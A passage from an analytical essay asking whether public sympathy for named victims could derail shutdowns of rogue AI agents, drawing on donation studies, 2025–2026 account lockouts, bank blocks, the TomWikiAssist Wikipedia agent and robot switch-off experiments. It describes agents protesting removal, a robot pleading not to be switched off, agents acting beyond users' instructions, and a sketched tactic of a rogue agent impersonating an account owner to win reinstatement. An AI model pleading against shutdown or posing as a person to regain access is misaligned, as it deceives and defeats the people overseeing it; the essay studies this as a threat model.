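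An earlier and larger study of influenza messages, *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*, helps to explain why such stories achieve so little. Its 3,952 participants read about a young victim, an old victim or influenza in general, or read nothing. Together, the two victim stories drew more sympathy than the general information (d = 0.37), but they had a much smaller effect on how likely people said they were to donate to an unrelated cause (d = 0.15). Sympathy was 0.73 points higher for the young victim than for the general information, but only 0.24 points higher for the old victim.

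Sympathy for a named person therefore does not translate fully into action, which weakens the fourth link in the argument for resistance. This gap also limits how much the hosting company can gain by publicizing someone the agents recently robbed. Readers would probably sympathize with the victim, especially a young one, but a plain explanation of what the agents were doing might win nearly as much support.

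Both pandemic teams wanted people to comply, so they named sick people rather than, for example, a restaurant owner whose business had failed under the restrictions. In a decision to suspend an AI agent, Fiona corresponds to the people the suspension protects, and the restaurant owner corresponds to the locked-out customer. The weak effect of Fiona's story is a reason to doubt that the restaurant owner's story would have a strong one, but neither team tested this.

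### Taking from one person to protect others

Wiss and colleagues' vaccine experiments come closest to putting the two sides into a single choice. Most subjects redirected a donation from one child to five others. But that child had never had the vaccine, whereas the customer already owns the files, and losing them will probably feel worse than never receiving a benefit.

Suppose the hosting company also discovers who launched the agents, so the public can be told the names of both the customer and the culprit. If Small and Loewenstein are right, the customer's name reduces support for the suspension and the culprit's name increases it, so support depends on which one the public hears more about. If outsiders instead go easier on identified offenders, both names reduce support, since readers will feel for the customer and look for excuses for the culprit.

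Timing makes the first possibility less useful to the company than it seems. A customer can speak to a reporter the next morning, but finding out who launched an agent may take weeks, and an agent that acted outside anyone's control may have no operator who intended the harm. While the company is deciding whether to reverse the suspension, the customer's name will often be the only one available.

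The preference for indirect harm doesn't depend on whether the victim is named, and it has held up better in replication than the other effects. How a company cuts off its customers will therefore probably affect the blame it receives more than whether one of them appears in the newspaper. The company can reduce blame by explaining that it seized 40 servers the agents were using and that 300 customers had sites on the same machines. This works only if it is true, because customers whose accounts were suspended one at a time will have emails showing that.

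## Customers locked out by mistake in 2026: Google, Anthropic and Meta

Public sympathy for a named customer puts a shutdown at risk only if the company then changes its decision. Between 2025 and the end of 2026, Meta, Anthropic and Google each faced such a choice after locking out customers who had apparently done nothing wrong. Their systems were screening for ordinary abuse, such as hijacked accounts or illegal images, rather than rogue AI agents, and most of these customers were false positives.

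A company that has locked out customers by mistake can reinstate the one who complained, improve its appeals so that everyone wrongly locked out gets back in sooner, or halt enforcement by dropping the rule or switching off the system that applies it. Only halting enforcement would directly defeat a shutdown of rogue agents, because the other two responses leave most of the agents' accounts closed.

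### Meta's accusations

In August 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told David Martinelli that it had disabled his Instagram account for breaching its standards on child sexual exploitation. Martinelli runs a dog daycare in Denver. He lost his Facebook account too, along with 20 years of memories and his main way of reaching customers. He appealed immediately, heard nothing and took his story to Denver7, a local television station. Weeks after the appeal he was still waiting.

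Denver7 used federal open records requests to find dozens of complaints from people who said that Meta had falsely accused them too. A petition against Meta's automated enforcement had more than 38,000 signatures by then. By January 30, 2026, it had nearly 56,000, according to Boston 25 News, a station in Massachusetts. Anyone can sign a petition, so the signatures don't show how many people lost accounts.

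Boston 25 interviewed three women who had lost Meta accounts. Meta disabled the Instagram account of Rachel Froio, a restaurant owner, over alleged child exploitation. She suspects the cause was a video of her staff captioned "love these kids". She followed the prompts and had the account back within days. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother, lost her Facebook account over the same accusation, possibly because of a family photograph with her first great-grandchild. A Meta representative phoned her after the station asked about her case, but days later she still had no access. Cheryl Gilson lost the accounts for her printing business in 2024, after what she thinks was an attempted hack. She had tried repeatedly to reach Meta but had still not heard back.

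Of the three stories, O'Connor's is the most like the appeals that raised money in the donation experiments. She faced a shocking accusation and had lost touch with a son who lives a thousand miles away. But Froio was the only woman back online, and she had used the ordinary recovery process.

The Miami television station WSVN runs a segment that takes up viewers' problems. Meta had flagged the account of DJ Qwon, a musician who gets bookings through Instagram, for copyright infringement. He got it back after the station stepped in. More than 20 other people had written to the station since an earlier story about a woman it had helped. One was Lee Price, an English martial arts teacher who lost his Facebook account as soon as he submitted a video selfie to prove he was a real person. He also lost contact with the support groups he had joined because his son has kidney disease. The broadcast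 named Price too, but he still had no account when it aired.

These restorations are weak evidence about public sympathy, because a reporter contacted Meta before any viewer could react. Meta may have acted to avoid a bad story, or the inquiry may have brought the case to an employee who could fix it. A report also can't include the effects of its own broadcast, so O'Connor and Price may have got their accounts back later.

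Meta says it improved its appeals, and it referred Boston 25 to a post that described them as faster, with fewer steps and AI assistance in eligible cases. According to the post, AI also helped Meta disable fewer accounts by mistake. Meta kept the automated checks and told WSVN that it was still adjusting them.

### Sixty accounts at Belo

On April 18, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American app for money transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Employees lost their conversation histories and the tools they had connected to Claude. Mint reports that the notice cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations without specifying any.

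Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X that the only way to appeal was to fill out a Google Form. He wrote that Belo would move its software development to Codex, a rival product from OpenAI, if the problem continued. Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his post went viral. In an email, it apologized for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina credited his post, writing "as always: Twitter is a service," and called the suspension an apparent false positive.

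Molina was the only person at Belo whom Mint named, and he complained on behalf of colleagues who stayed anonymous. Readers learned about stalled work at a software company, not about a child, a family or a ruined business. Anthropic still reversed the suspension, so a company may reverse one without a sympathetic victim. But Anthropic had also received a formal appeal and a public threat to leave, and the timing doesn't show whether the complaint, the appeal or the threat led to the reversal.

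Anthropic reinstated one organization, but Mint reports no change to the usage policy, the appeal form or the system that had flagged Belo. Customers without a chief technology officer to speak for them may give up. TechRadar's *'I'm not risking my Gmail account'* quotes an anonymous Reddit user who had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts and did not care, because opening a new one was easy. Whether those suspensions were mistakes is unknown.

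### A dormant Google account

Losing a Google account is more serious, because it can hold a person's email and photographs and receive password resets for other services. On November 28, 2026, Noah Dunnagan, a support engineer at the hosting company Railway, posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled one of his accounts. The notice said that the account seemed to have been used with other accounts to break Google's policies, possibly by a bot. Google would consider deleting it starting in October 2027.

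Dunnagan said this happened during an identity check for Antigravity, Google's app for writing software with AI agents. Developers concluded that they could lose their email by using Google's AI. Logan Kilpatrick of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, publicly promised a fix. Google restored the account on November 29, less than 17 hours after the complaint, according to Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026). By the next day the post had more than 4.6 million views.

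Dunnagan had left this secondary account unused for some time, then activated a free trial he had received as a gift. Google said that this combination had misled its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, and that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" unrelated to AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed this. Playtech's *Google i-a blocat contul din greșeală* adds that Dunnagan already knew people at DeepMind and hoped the episode would help people without such contacts.

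Dunnagan's own loss was mild, since he rarely used the account and had it back within a day. The people who spread his post mostly wrote about what they might lose. Steve Ruiz, who founded the software company tldraw, said he was "terrified" of using his own Gemini subscription. This kind of fear does not depend on how much sympathy the victim deserves. Fiona's story in the pandemic experiments appealed to a similar fear by warning readers that they could be next.

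A second, more vivid complaint came from Ed Andersen, a developer with a YouTube channel. He wrote that he had tried to buy fried chicken with his phone and that Google had frozen his payments account, which cut off his advertising and video income. Elon Musk replied that if people could not buy food, it was "a four-alarm fire". Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that Andersen never said he had lost his whole Google account, a distinction that was lost as the post spread. Andersen later clarified that the freeze had happened a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Google Account Suspensions a 'Four-Alarm Fire'* (2026).

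It had taken Andersen weeks of support cases to end that freeze, whereas Dunnagan waited less than a day. Kilpatrick contacted Andersen personally once Andersen's post became popular. This suggests that a viral post speeds up a response, although a payments freeze may also take longer to resolve than a login suspension.

Other people had similar problems that week and got less attention. *Google банит вайбкодеров* (2026), a Russian news report, describes complaints on Google's developer forum. On November 25, three days before Dunnagan's post, one user wrote that Google had disabled their personal account after they logged in to Antigravity from a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Another lost access after installing Antigravity on two computers and changing the account's region.

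Being identified by name did not guarantee customers a quick reversal either. India TV's *Google admits mistake after users report sudden account bans* (2026) names Arlo Gilbert, a developer whose account Google suspended shortly after he tested a paid plan with Hermes, an outside tool. The article does not mention his account being restored. Google's terms prohibit connecting an Antigravity login to such tools, so Google may not have regarded this suspension as a mistake.

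### What Google changed

Pichai promised to expand text-message verification from December 1 so that more people could unlock their own accounts in seconds. This improves appeals for customers whose cases got no publicity.

Google also rewrote Antigravity's terms that day. Customers who violate them now lose access to Antigravity but keep the rest of their Google account (Copes, 2026, *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*). Customers still may not share accounts or pass their login to unapproved tools.

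TechRadar credits user outrage for the new terms. The outrage probably pushed Google to write down a policy it already favored, since Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, had said on November 16 that penalties should stay within the app. It probably also pushed Google to address a fear that Dunnagan's case had not justified, because that suspension came from the system that looks for hijacked accounts, not from the old terms.

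Google kept the system that made the mistake. The company said that it suspends accounts to protect real users from hijackers, and that worried users often ask first whether Google has restricted access. It named none of the users it said it was protecting, while millions of people had seen Dunnagan's post.

### Was it the person, the error or the audience?

Companies might reverse a suspension because they can see a particular person suffering, because the suspension was plainly wrong, or because many people are watching. These explanations overlap in Dunnagan's case, but two other Google suspensions help to separate them.

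In one case, Google closed the accounts of two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, over photographs they had taken of their young sons' genitals for medical reasons. Gizmodo summarizes the *New York Times* investigation that made the closures public in 2022. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google kept the accounts closed. Even after national press coverage of the San Francisco father, called Mark in the article, and his sick toddler, Google did not accept that it had made a mistake.

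The other involved Railway, Dunnagan's employer. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, suspended Railway during an automated sweep meant to stop a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that the sweep also hit other accounts but does not name them. Google lifted Railway's suspension within about nine minutes, too soon for press coverage to have had an effect, but Railway's customers waited about eight hours for full service to return. Railway spends at least $10 million a year with Google Cloud.

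| Customer | Who knew about it | Did the company accept that it was wrong? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway (Google) | Hardly anyone at first | Not stated | Suspension lifted in about 9 minutes |
| Belo (Anthropic) | Readers of a viral post | Yes | Restored after more than 15 hours |
| Noah Dunnagan (Google) | Millions on X | Yes | Restored in under 17 hours |
| Rachel Froio (Meta) | Local television viewers | Not stated | Restored within days |
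| Linda O'Connor (Meta) | Local television viewers | Not stated | Phone call, then still waiting |
| Cheryl Gilson (Meta) | Local television viewers | No reply | No access after more than a year |
| Two fathers (Google) | National newspaper readers | No | Accounts stayed closed |

Publicity seems to help mainly by getting an employee to look at the case. It did not help the fathers, so it is not enough when the company believes its suspension was right. An apparent error is not enough either, because the company has to examine the case before it can find the mistake. The Railway reversal suggests that a large account can get an employee to look without press coverage.

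Companies tend to admit errors in the cases they reverse, so we can't judge from their admissions how obvious the errors were beforehand. The two fathers' cases are the only ones here with an independent verdict, and Google disagreed with it both times. The type of accusation may also matter, because a company that wrongly returns an account to someone who abuses children faces far worse consequences than one that wrongly returns a dormant account. But Meta gave Froio her account back after the same kind of accusation.

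These cases cannot show whether identifying the customer made a difference, because every widely seen complaint came from a particular person or firm. Testing this would require pairs of equally popular complaints about equally clear mistakes, with the customer identified in only one of each pair. The customers with the most moving stories did not get the fastest help. O'Connor and Price had more moving stories than Dunnagan, but he had a large following among people who build and buy AI tools. Sharma's report, published after Google had restored the account, still called him only Noah.

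### Lockouts that nobody publicized

All these customers reached a reporter or a large audience, so they are a poor sample of the people companies lock out by mistake, and their stories alone can't show how much the publicity helped. Suppose ten wrongly suspended customers attract wide attention and all get their accounts back within a day. Publicity made the difference for about one of them if ordinary appeals restore 90% of accounts that quickly, but for about nine if appeals restore only 10%.

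Posts on Google's developer forum show a little of what happens to locked-out customers whose cases get no publicity. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a paying customer reports hearing nothing for about seven days after appealing on May 20, although the form promised an answer within 24 to 72 hours. Google's support staff sent the customer to the help page of GitHub, a different company. In *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, another customer had asked Google's AI to read the privacy policy of a shop's website shortly before the suspension. Two weeks after the appeal, no human had replied. Both customers lost Google's AI coding tools but not their email. The forum leaves out people who didn't know where to post or gave up without posting.

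Comparing the same customer before and after publicity is better, but other things can change at the same time. The founder of SSLMate, a software company, writes on agwa.name that he appealed a Google Cloud suspension on a Friday, and that an automated email on Sunday told him Google had cut off the company completely. On Monday his post about it reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. Google reinstated most of his projects shortly afterwards and the rest within hours, without explaining why. The post may well have prompted this, but Monday was also the first working day after his appeal.

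The companies could show whether press coverage speeds up appeals by publishing how long appeals take with and without it. Google says only that false positives are rare. With a billion accounts, even one wrongful suspension per 100,000 would lock out 10,000 people. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that some users found files and emails missing after they regained access, though Google says it does not delete data during a temporary lock.

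### What the pressure would do to a shutdown

All three companies reinstated customers, and Google and Meta also announced better appeals, but none halted enforcement. Google came closest in February 2026, when it reinstated everyone it had barred from Antigravity for using outside tools. It still prohibited those tools and named some of them (PiunikaWeb, 2026). A mass reinstatement like that would be dangerous in a shutdown, because the rogue agents' accounts could be restored along with everyone else's.

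Reinstating one customer after a check barely weakens a shutdown. The effect of better appeals is harder to judge, because a quick test that lets customers in may also let agents in. IlSoftware.it's *Google blocca gli account per errore* (2026) notes that text messages are vulnerable to interception and to SIM swapping, in which an attacker takes over someone's phone number. It asks why Google does not rely more on passkeys, the cryptographic keys that customers may already have linked to their accounts.

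The effect of letting customers unlock their own accounts depends on how well the test keeps agents out. Suppose the hosting company with 10,000 flagged accounts uses a text-message test that unlocks 95% of the 300 customer accounts and 2% of the 9,700 agent-run accounts. Customers would recover 285 accounts and agents 194. Agents would hold about 40% of the reopened accounts, but 98% of the agent-run accounts would stay closed. If agents learned to pass half the time, they would recover 4,850 accounts, and the company would have reversed half of its shutdown without deciding to do so.

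Meta, Anthropic and Google could also restore access with little risk to others. Letting Belo's employees work again did not leave anyone exposed to a crime, and once Google knew that Dunnagan was the real owner, it had no reason to keep his account closed. The decision is harder when the owner is innocent but the flag is correct, as it may have been for a South Carolina business whose own AI assistant triggered a suspension. If the provider restores such an account before anyone has stopped the agent, the agent regains access too.

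## Accounts cut off because an AI agent was using them

In November 2026, Meta locked Joe Thomas out of his company's Facebook pages after its systems correctly detected that software was operating them. Thomas had given an AI agent access to the pages, and the agent then ran the campaign to get them back. That year, Wikipedia also blocked an agent that someone had assigned to write articles, and large American banks turned away agents that customers had sent into their accounts.

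None of these agents was clearly rogue, since each worked for someone who had chosen to use it. But the platforms had not agreed to give the agents access and could not easily tell whose instructions they were following. A hosting company with 10,000 flagged accounts would have the same problem.

### Baby Mia and the countertop business

Thomas, who is 58, sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina and finds customers through Facebook ads. He set up an assistant on Muse, Meta's AI agent, and named it Baby Mia after his granddaughter. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that Baby Mia published promotional videos with digital versions of Thomas and his wife. After he connected it to his Facebook accounts, Meta's moderation systems flagged its activity as suspicious and disabled his pages for about a week. Thomas says he lost at least $25,000 of work.

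Baby Mia then sent more than 100 messages on Thomas's behalf. They went to his senator and congressional representative, several lawyers, the FBI, two federal regulators, California's attorney general, journalists and Meta. It also faxed Donald Trump's office. Thomas says he left the whole matter to the agent, according to Heute's *KI-Agent klagt seinen Schöpfer Meta*.

Senator Tim Scott's office took up the case. Thomas signed a release allowing the office to use his personal data, and etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026) reports that the form listed Baby Mia as a person to keep informed. A Meta employee contacted Thomas, and he soon had his pages back. His lawsuit for $75,000 was still open on November 24, and no court has decided whether Meta is liable. HeadTopics' *US-Unternehmer klagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar nach KI-gesteuerter Sperrung*, an aggregator's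 account, dates the filing to November 16 and says he is claiming three times his lost work under a state law on unfair business practices.

Public sympathy probably did not lead Meta to restore Thomas's pages, because the news reports that made the dispute famous already said he had them back. The senator's office seems to have gotten an employee to look at the case, as a reporter's call or a $10 million contract did in other lockouts. The lawsuit may have helped too. The pages went down just over a week before Thomas filed it and stayed down for about a week, so he probably regained access around the time he filed.

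Staff in a senator's office can help a constituent without feeling sorry for him, but they need his name and signature. The people a suspension protects can't provide these, so a locked-out customer has an advantage even if the identifiable victim effect is zero.

Agents like Baby Mia could widen this advantage, since a customer who would once have given up can now have an agent write and send 100 letters. If all 300 of the hosting company's legitimate customers did this, they would send 30,000 letters. But the agents running the other 9,700 accounts can write letters too. If one in ten of those accounts sent 100 letters each, the company would receive another 97,000, and it could no longer treat a complaint as a sign that a person owned the account.

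### An agent that protested

TomWikiAssist was the Wikipedia account of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and run with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. The Wikipedian's article *TomWikiAssist* says it began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles on AI safety and forecasting. On March 6, volunteers who check new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated, and the agent confirmed it was an AI. It had not applied for the approval Wikipedia requires of automated editors. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent went silent. An administrator then blocked the account.

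Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss the account. Less than a week later, the administrator used that page to ask what the agent had been for, and it replied at length, naming its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. The agent responded with a formal complaint about the editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks and objecting to the editor's use of "clanker", an insult for robots. The block prevented it from filing the complaint in the proper place, so it asked an uninvolved editor to do so. Administrators instead stopped it from editing the talk page.

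On March 12, the agent gave its side in a blog post, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The agent called the block "Fair" but objected to the editors' questions about who ran it and whether it had chosen its topics itself. It ends the post with "I can't reply." The post has many of the features that make a victim identifiable: a name, a first-person story and a grievance against particular people.

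The post is poor evidence of what an agent would do unprompted, though. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. The post also omits the conduct complaint.

Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction", but Wikipedia's rules became stricter. On March 20, Wikipedia adopted a policy against using language models to write or rewrite articles, which editors had approved by 40 votes to 2, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). The agent probably had little to do with the policy, because editors had been debating how to handle AI agents since mid-February, before its first edits.

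### Bank customers whom nobody named

On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that major American banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that day that the banks had restricted the agents' access. Some customers had given an assistant their username and password, which usually breaks the bank's terms.

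Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were largely following their users' instructions. Some seem to have gone further, for instance by phoning a bank to complain without asking the account holder. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official admitted to Axios that banks have difficulty distinguishing agents authorized by customers from those that have gone rogue.

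The banks responded more narrowly than Meta, shutting out the agent but leaving the customer's account open. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but approved services can still read account information. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, blocks agents including Muse. Its chief executive put the blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Customers who had let software move their money must now do it themselves, an inconvenience that is unlikely to make the local news.

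The people the banks were protecting were equally invisible. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money to these agents, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms. The banks acted on the risk of harm. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on October 13. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes him and also points to a commercial motive, since an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a rival that pays more interest.

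David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House's AI czar, defended these customers. He wrote on X that there was "a world of difference" between agents that users had authorized and rogue ones, and he wanted banks to support the authorized kind. But he also suggested that banks could limit agents to reading account data, which several banks already allowed or were preparing to allow, so his objection gave them little reason to change course.

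The banks' approach would not work in every case. Schwab can block Muse at the login page because the customer and the agent are separate visitors. If an agent has taken over a hosting account and runs its programs there, the hosting company may have to close the account to stop it.

### Attention is not sympathy

| Who was cut off | What they lost | Who spoke for them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
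| Joe Thomas (Meta) | At least $25,000 of work, by his account | His agent and a senator's office | Pages back after about a week; lawsuit open |
| TomWikiAssist (Wikipedia) | An editing account | The agent and its operator | Block stayed, and talk page closed too |
| Customers using agents (banks) | Transfers and purchases by software | David Sacks | No transactions by outside agents, some read-only access |

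Only Thomas got a decision reversed. He was the only named person to lose service, which fits the identifiable victim effect, but other explanations fit just as well. His income depended on the pages, the agent was following his wishes, and Meta could easily restore access. TomWikiAssist had a name and plenty of publicity, but it had less access after its protest than before.

Nobody seems to have asked the public whom it sided with in any of the three disputes. The coverage shows what interested reporters, but not whether readers felt sorry for the subjects. In Thomas's case, reporters were mostly interested in the oddity of an AI agent helping to sue the company that made it. Heute called the story bizarre. Gizmodo treated TomWikiAssist as a joke and suggested that it would soon be a guest on Joe Rogan's podcast.

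Wikipedia's 40-to-2 vote measured only the opinions of 42 volunteers, and only about AI-written text. The closest figures on the banks' blocks are in PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Of the people it classes as AI power users, 37% manage their money mainly with AI, so the blocks could hurt some customers. Consumers also want to approve a purchase before an agent makes it, which suggests that they would accept some limits. Neither finding shows whether people approve of the blocks.

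### The robot that asked to stay on

People might sympathize with an agent such as TomWikiAssist, which would make it an identified victim of its own shutdown. This possibility did not arise in the donation experiments, but experiments with robots and chatbots have tested something close to it.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, studied 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about its coming birthday with some participants and kept to the task with the rest. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying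 it was scared of never seeing the light again, and stayed silent with the other 42.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the other 42 (2%). The groups were small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The gap corresponds to a correlation of about .38, far above the .05 that Lee and Feeley found for identified victims in charity appeals.

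But the two figures measure different things. Everyone in the experiment had met the same robot, so it was equally identified in both groups, and only the plea differed. The jokes and the birthday, the nearest equivalent to a victim's personal story, did not significantly affect whether people switched it off.

Not all of the 13 people who left the robot on did so out of sympathy. Some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, but others were curious whether it would keep talking or worried about pressing the wrong thing. Those who switched it off took ten seconds on average after the plea and under five without it. A delay of about five seconds wouldn't matter to a hosting company, so only the refusals are relevant to a shutdown.

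Participants also lost nothing and endangered nobody by leaving the robot on, and the experimenter had only offered them the choice. People behave differently when they are told what to do. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a researcher told participants to give a robot stronger and stronger electric shocks. The participants showed compassion and discomfort, but all of them went up to the maximum. In another experiment, all the participants smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to. An employee whose manager has ordered an account closed is more like these participants than like a student with a free choice.

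*It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which people who liked robots were more likely than people who disliked them to grant a robot's request not to be turned off. In the paper's own experiment, 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were watching them. The students then pressed the arm's off button. Most said the arm had "died" if its motors all cut out at once, but had gone to sleep if it folded up slowly first.

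Small details of a shutdown can therefore change how it feels to the person doing it. But Oberlender and Erel measured how students interpreted the shutdown, not whether they would refuse to carry it out. Someone who closes 10,000 accounts from a control panel also doesn't see anything collapse.

### Chatbots that describe pain

A rogue agent would more likely plead in writing, so experiments with chatbots are a better guide. *Moral Concern for AI* describes one in which 498 Americans played a three-round game with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round they chose whether to harm the model for a small bonus. If they did, it produced a vivid description of suffering, and if they gave up the bonus, it produced a message of thanks. On average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, although they generally doubted that an AI can suffer.

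In an earlier study by Allen and Caviola, the average was about 1.8 rounds. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that many of those participants called harming the AI "just wrong", or thought it showed bad character or a tendency to harm others. A person can therefore hold back out of concern for their own conduct, without believing that the machine is a victim. This motive could persist no matter how much technical explanation they receive that the agent feels nothing.

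Still, an average of 1.4 rounds means people chose the money nearly half the time, even though they could see the model's complaints. People also seem to treat machines worse than they treat each other. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* summarizes nine experiments with nearly 2,000 participants, who expected artificial agents to cooperate as much as humans do but exploited them more than they exploited humans.

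### If a rogue agent asked not to be shut down

The robot in the switch-off experiment had done no harm, whereas a rogue agent would have harmed people or be about to. Sparing the agent would also do other people far more harm than the loss of a small bonus. Both differences should make people less willing to leave it running, so 30% is better read as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. None of the experiments here had people weigh a machine's plea against danger to other people, as a shutdown decision requires.

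TomWikiAssist, a real AI agent, objected to its removal from Wikipedia, but the editors who read its complaint were not persuaded. Many of them had spent years removing AI text from the encyclopedia, so they were hard to persuade. The agent also lost much less than it would in a shutdown, because it was still running and could still publish a blog.

The number of agents could matter too. The robot in the laboratory was a single machine in the same room as the participant, whereas a provider may be closing thousands of accounts that run copies of one program, and it is unclear which copy people would feel sorry for. If Kogut and Ritov's result for sick children held for agents, a single agent with a name and a blog would attract more concern than the thousands, but the large replication of that result gives little reason to expect this.

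A rogue agent may do better by appealing on behalf of a person instead of itself. Agents are already phoning banks' call centers, and Baby Mia's letters got a senator's office to act for Thomas. An agent in a hijacked hosting account could write as the baker who owns it, describe the lost orders and ask for the account back. Readers and support staff would sympathize with the baker, and reinstating the account would return it to the agent. The baker may be real and losing money, so the company cannot dismiss such a letter. It can contact the owner through a phone number or address that the agent does not control, and remove the agent before reopening the account.

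## Servers and addresses blocked with innocent users on them: No-IP and Spain's football blocks

If a company closes a baker's account because an agent hijacked it, the baker can write to the company. A website owner has fewer options when someone blocks an internet address that thousands of sites share, because the site's host did not impose the block and cannot lift it. Such a block can also cut off far more people than a wave of mistaken suspensions.

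In 2014, Microsoft took control of domain names belonging to an American company, No-IP, to stop criminals from using them. By No-IP's count, 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft gave most of the names back after two days. In Spain, internet providers have blocked IP addresses during football matches since February 2025, making hundreds of thousands of unrelated websites unreachable. The Spanish press has named several people whose work suffered, but the blocks were still happening in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that naming bystanders is not enough to end a takedown.

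### Microsoft and No-IP

The numeric address of a home internet connection often changes. No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, called a hostname, and keeps it pointed at the current address, so a shopkeeper can check the shop's security camera from home. Criminals also use the service, infecting computers with a program that looks up a hostname and follows commands from the machine it points to. If investigators shut that machine down, the criminals point the hostname at another one.

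Microsoft had detected two of these programs, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, more than 7.4 million times in a year, according to *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014). Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, complained that No-IP had done too little about them despite many reports from security researchers. But Dmitri Alperovitch of the security firm CrowdStrike had found No-IP responsive to researchers and the police, according to *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* (Paganini, 2014).

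On June 19, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an emergency order without telling No-IP. The court granted it on June 26, and on June 30 Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains, so its servers answered every request for a hostname under them. Ullrich (2014) explains in *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* that the order allowed Microsoft to block only the malicious names, because legitimate ones far outnumbered them. Microsoft therefore had to keep answering requests for the legitimate names, but its servers could not keep up. No-IP said in a statement, reproduced in Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, that its customers were sending billions of requests that Microsoft could not handle.

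Microsoft listed 22,000 abusive hostnames. According to SecurityWeek, No-IP replied that only a fraction of those were still active, and took this to mean that its staff had already banned many of them. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports that nearly 5 million hostnames went offline and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. On these figures, fewer than one name in 200 was malicious, and about 80 customer websites and devices became unreachable for each malicious name. By comparison, the hosting company with 10,000 flagged accounts would cut off one customer for every 32 agent-run accounts.

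Most of the complaints came from No-IP, which said that one email or phone call to its abuse team would have been enough to remove the malicious names. EFF, the American digital-rights group, objected that Microsoft had not warned the company or its millions of innocent users, but acknowledged that the criminals' networks had gone down and that the internet was better for it. Individual customers hardly appear in the coverage. CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains* mentions that some customers of a computer reseller had lost their security video, but doesn't name the reseller or the customers.

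Microsoft returned most of the domains on July 2, after No-IP and its lawyers contacted the company. No-IP (2014) said Microsoft did so because it could not restore service to the innocent customers. The two companies settled on July 9. Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals, and attributed the outages to a technical error. Both agreed to permanently disable the hostnames that had controlled the malware, which was what Microsoft had gone to court for.

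### Spain's match-day blocks

Cloudflare, an American company that may carry almost a fifth of the world's internet traffic, sits between websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and absorb attacks. Thousands of its customers can share one IP address, so an internet provider that blocks the address to stop one site also blocks all the others, including unrelated ones.

Pirate streams of football matches also use Cloudflare. LaLiga, Spain's professional football league, and a pay-television company owned by Telefónica sued the country's main internet providers. On December 18, 2024, Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona ordered the providers to block the addresses that the streams used. The order is dynamic, so LaLiga can add addresses without a judge approving each one, according to TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown*. When a match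 begins, about 50 analysts start searching for pirate streams, according to AP's *La Liga española enfrenta a Cloudflare por piratería*.

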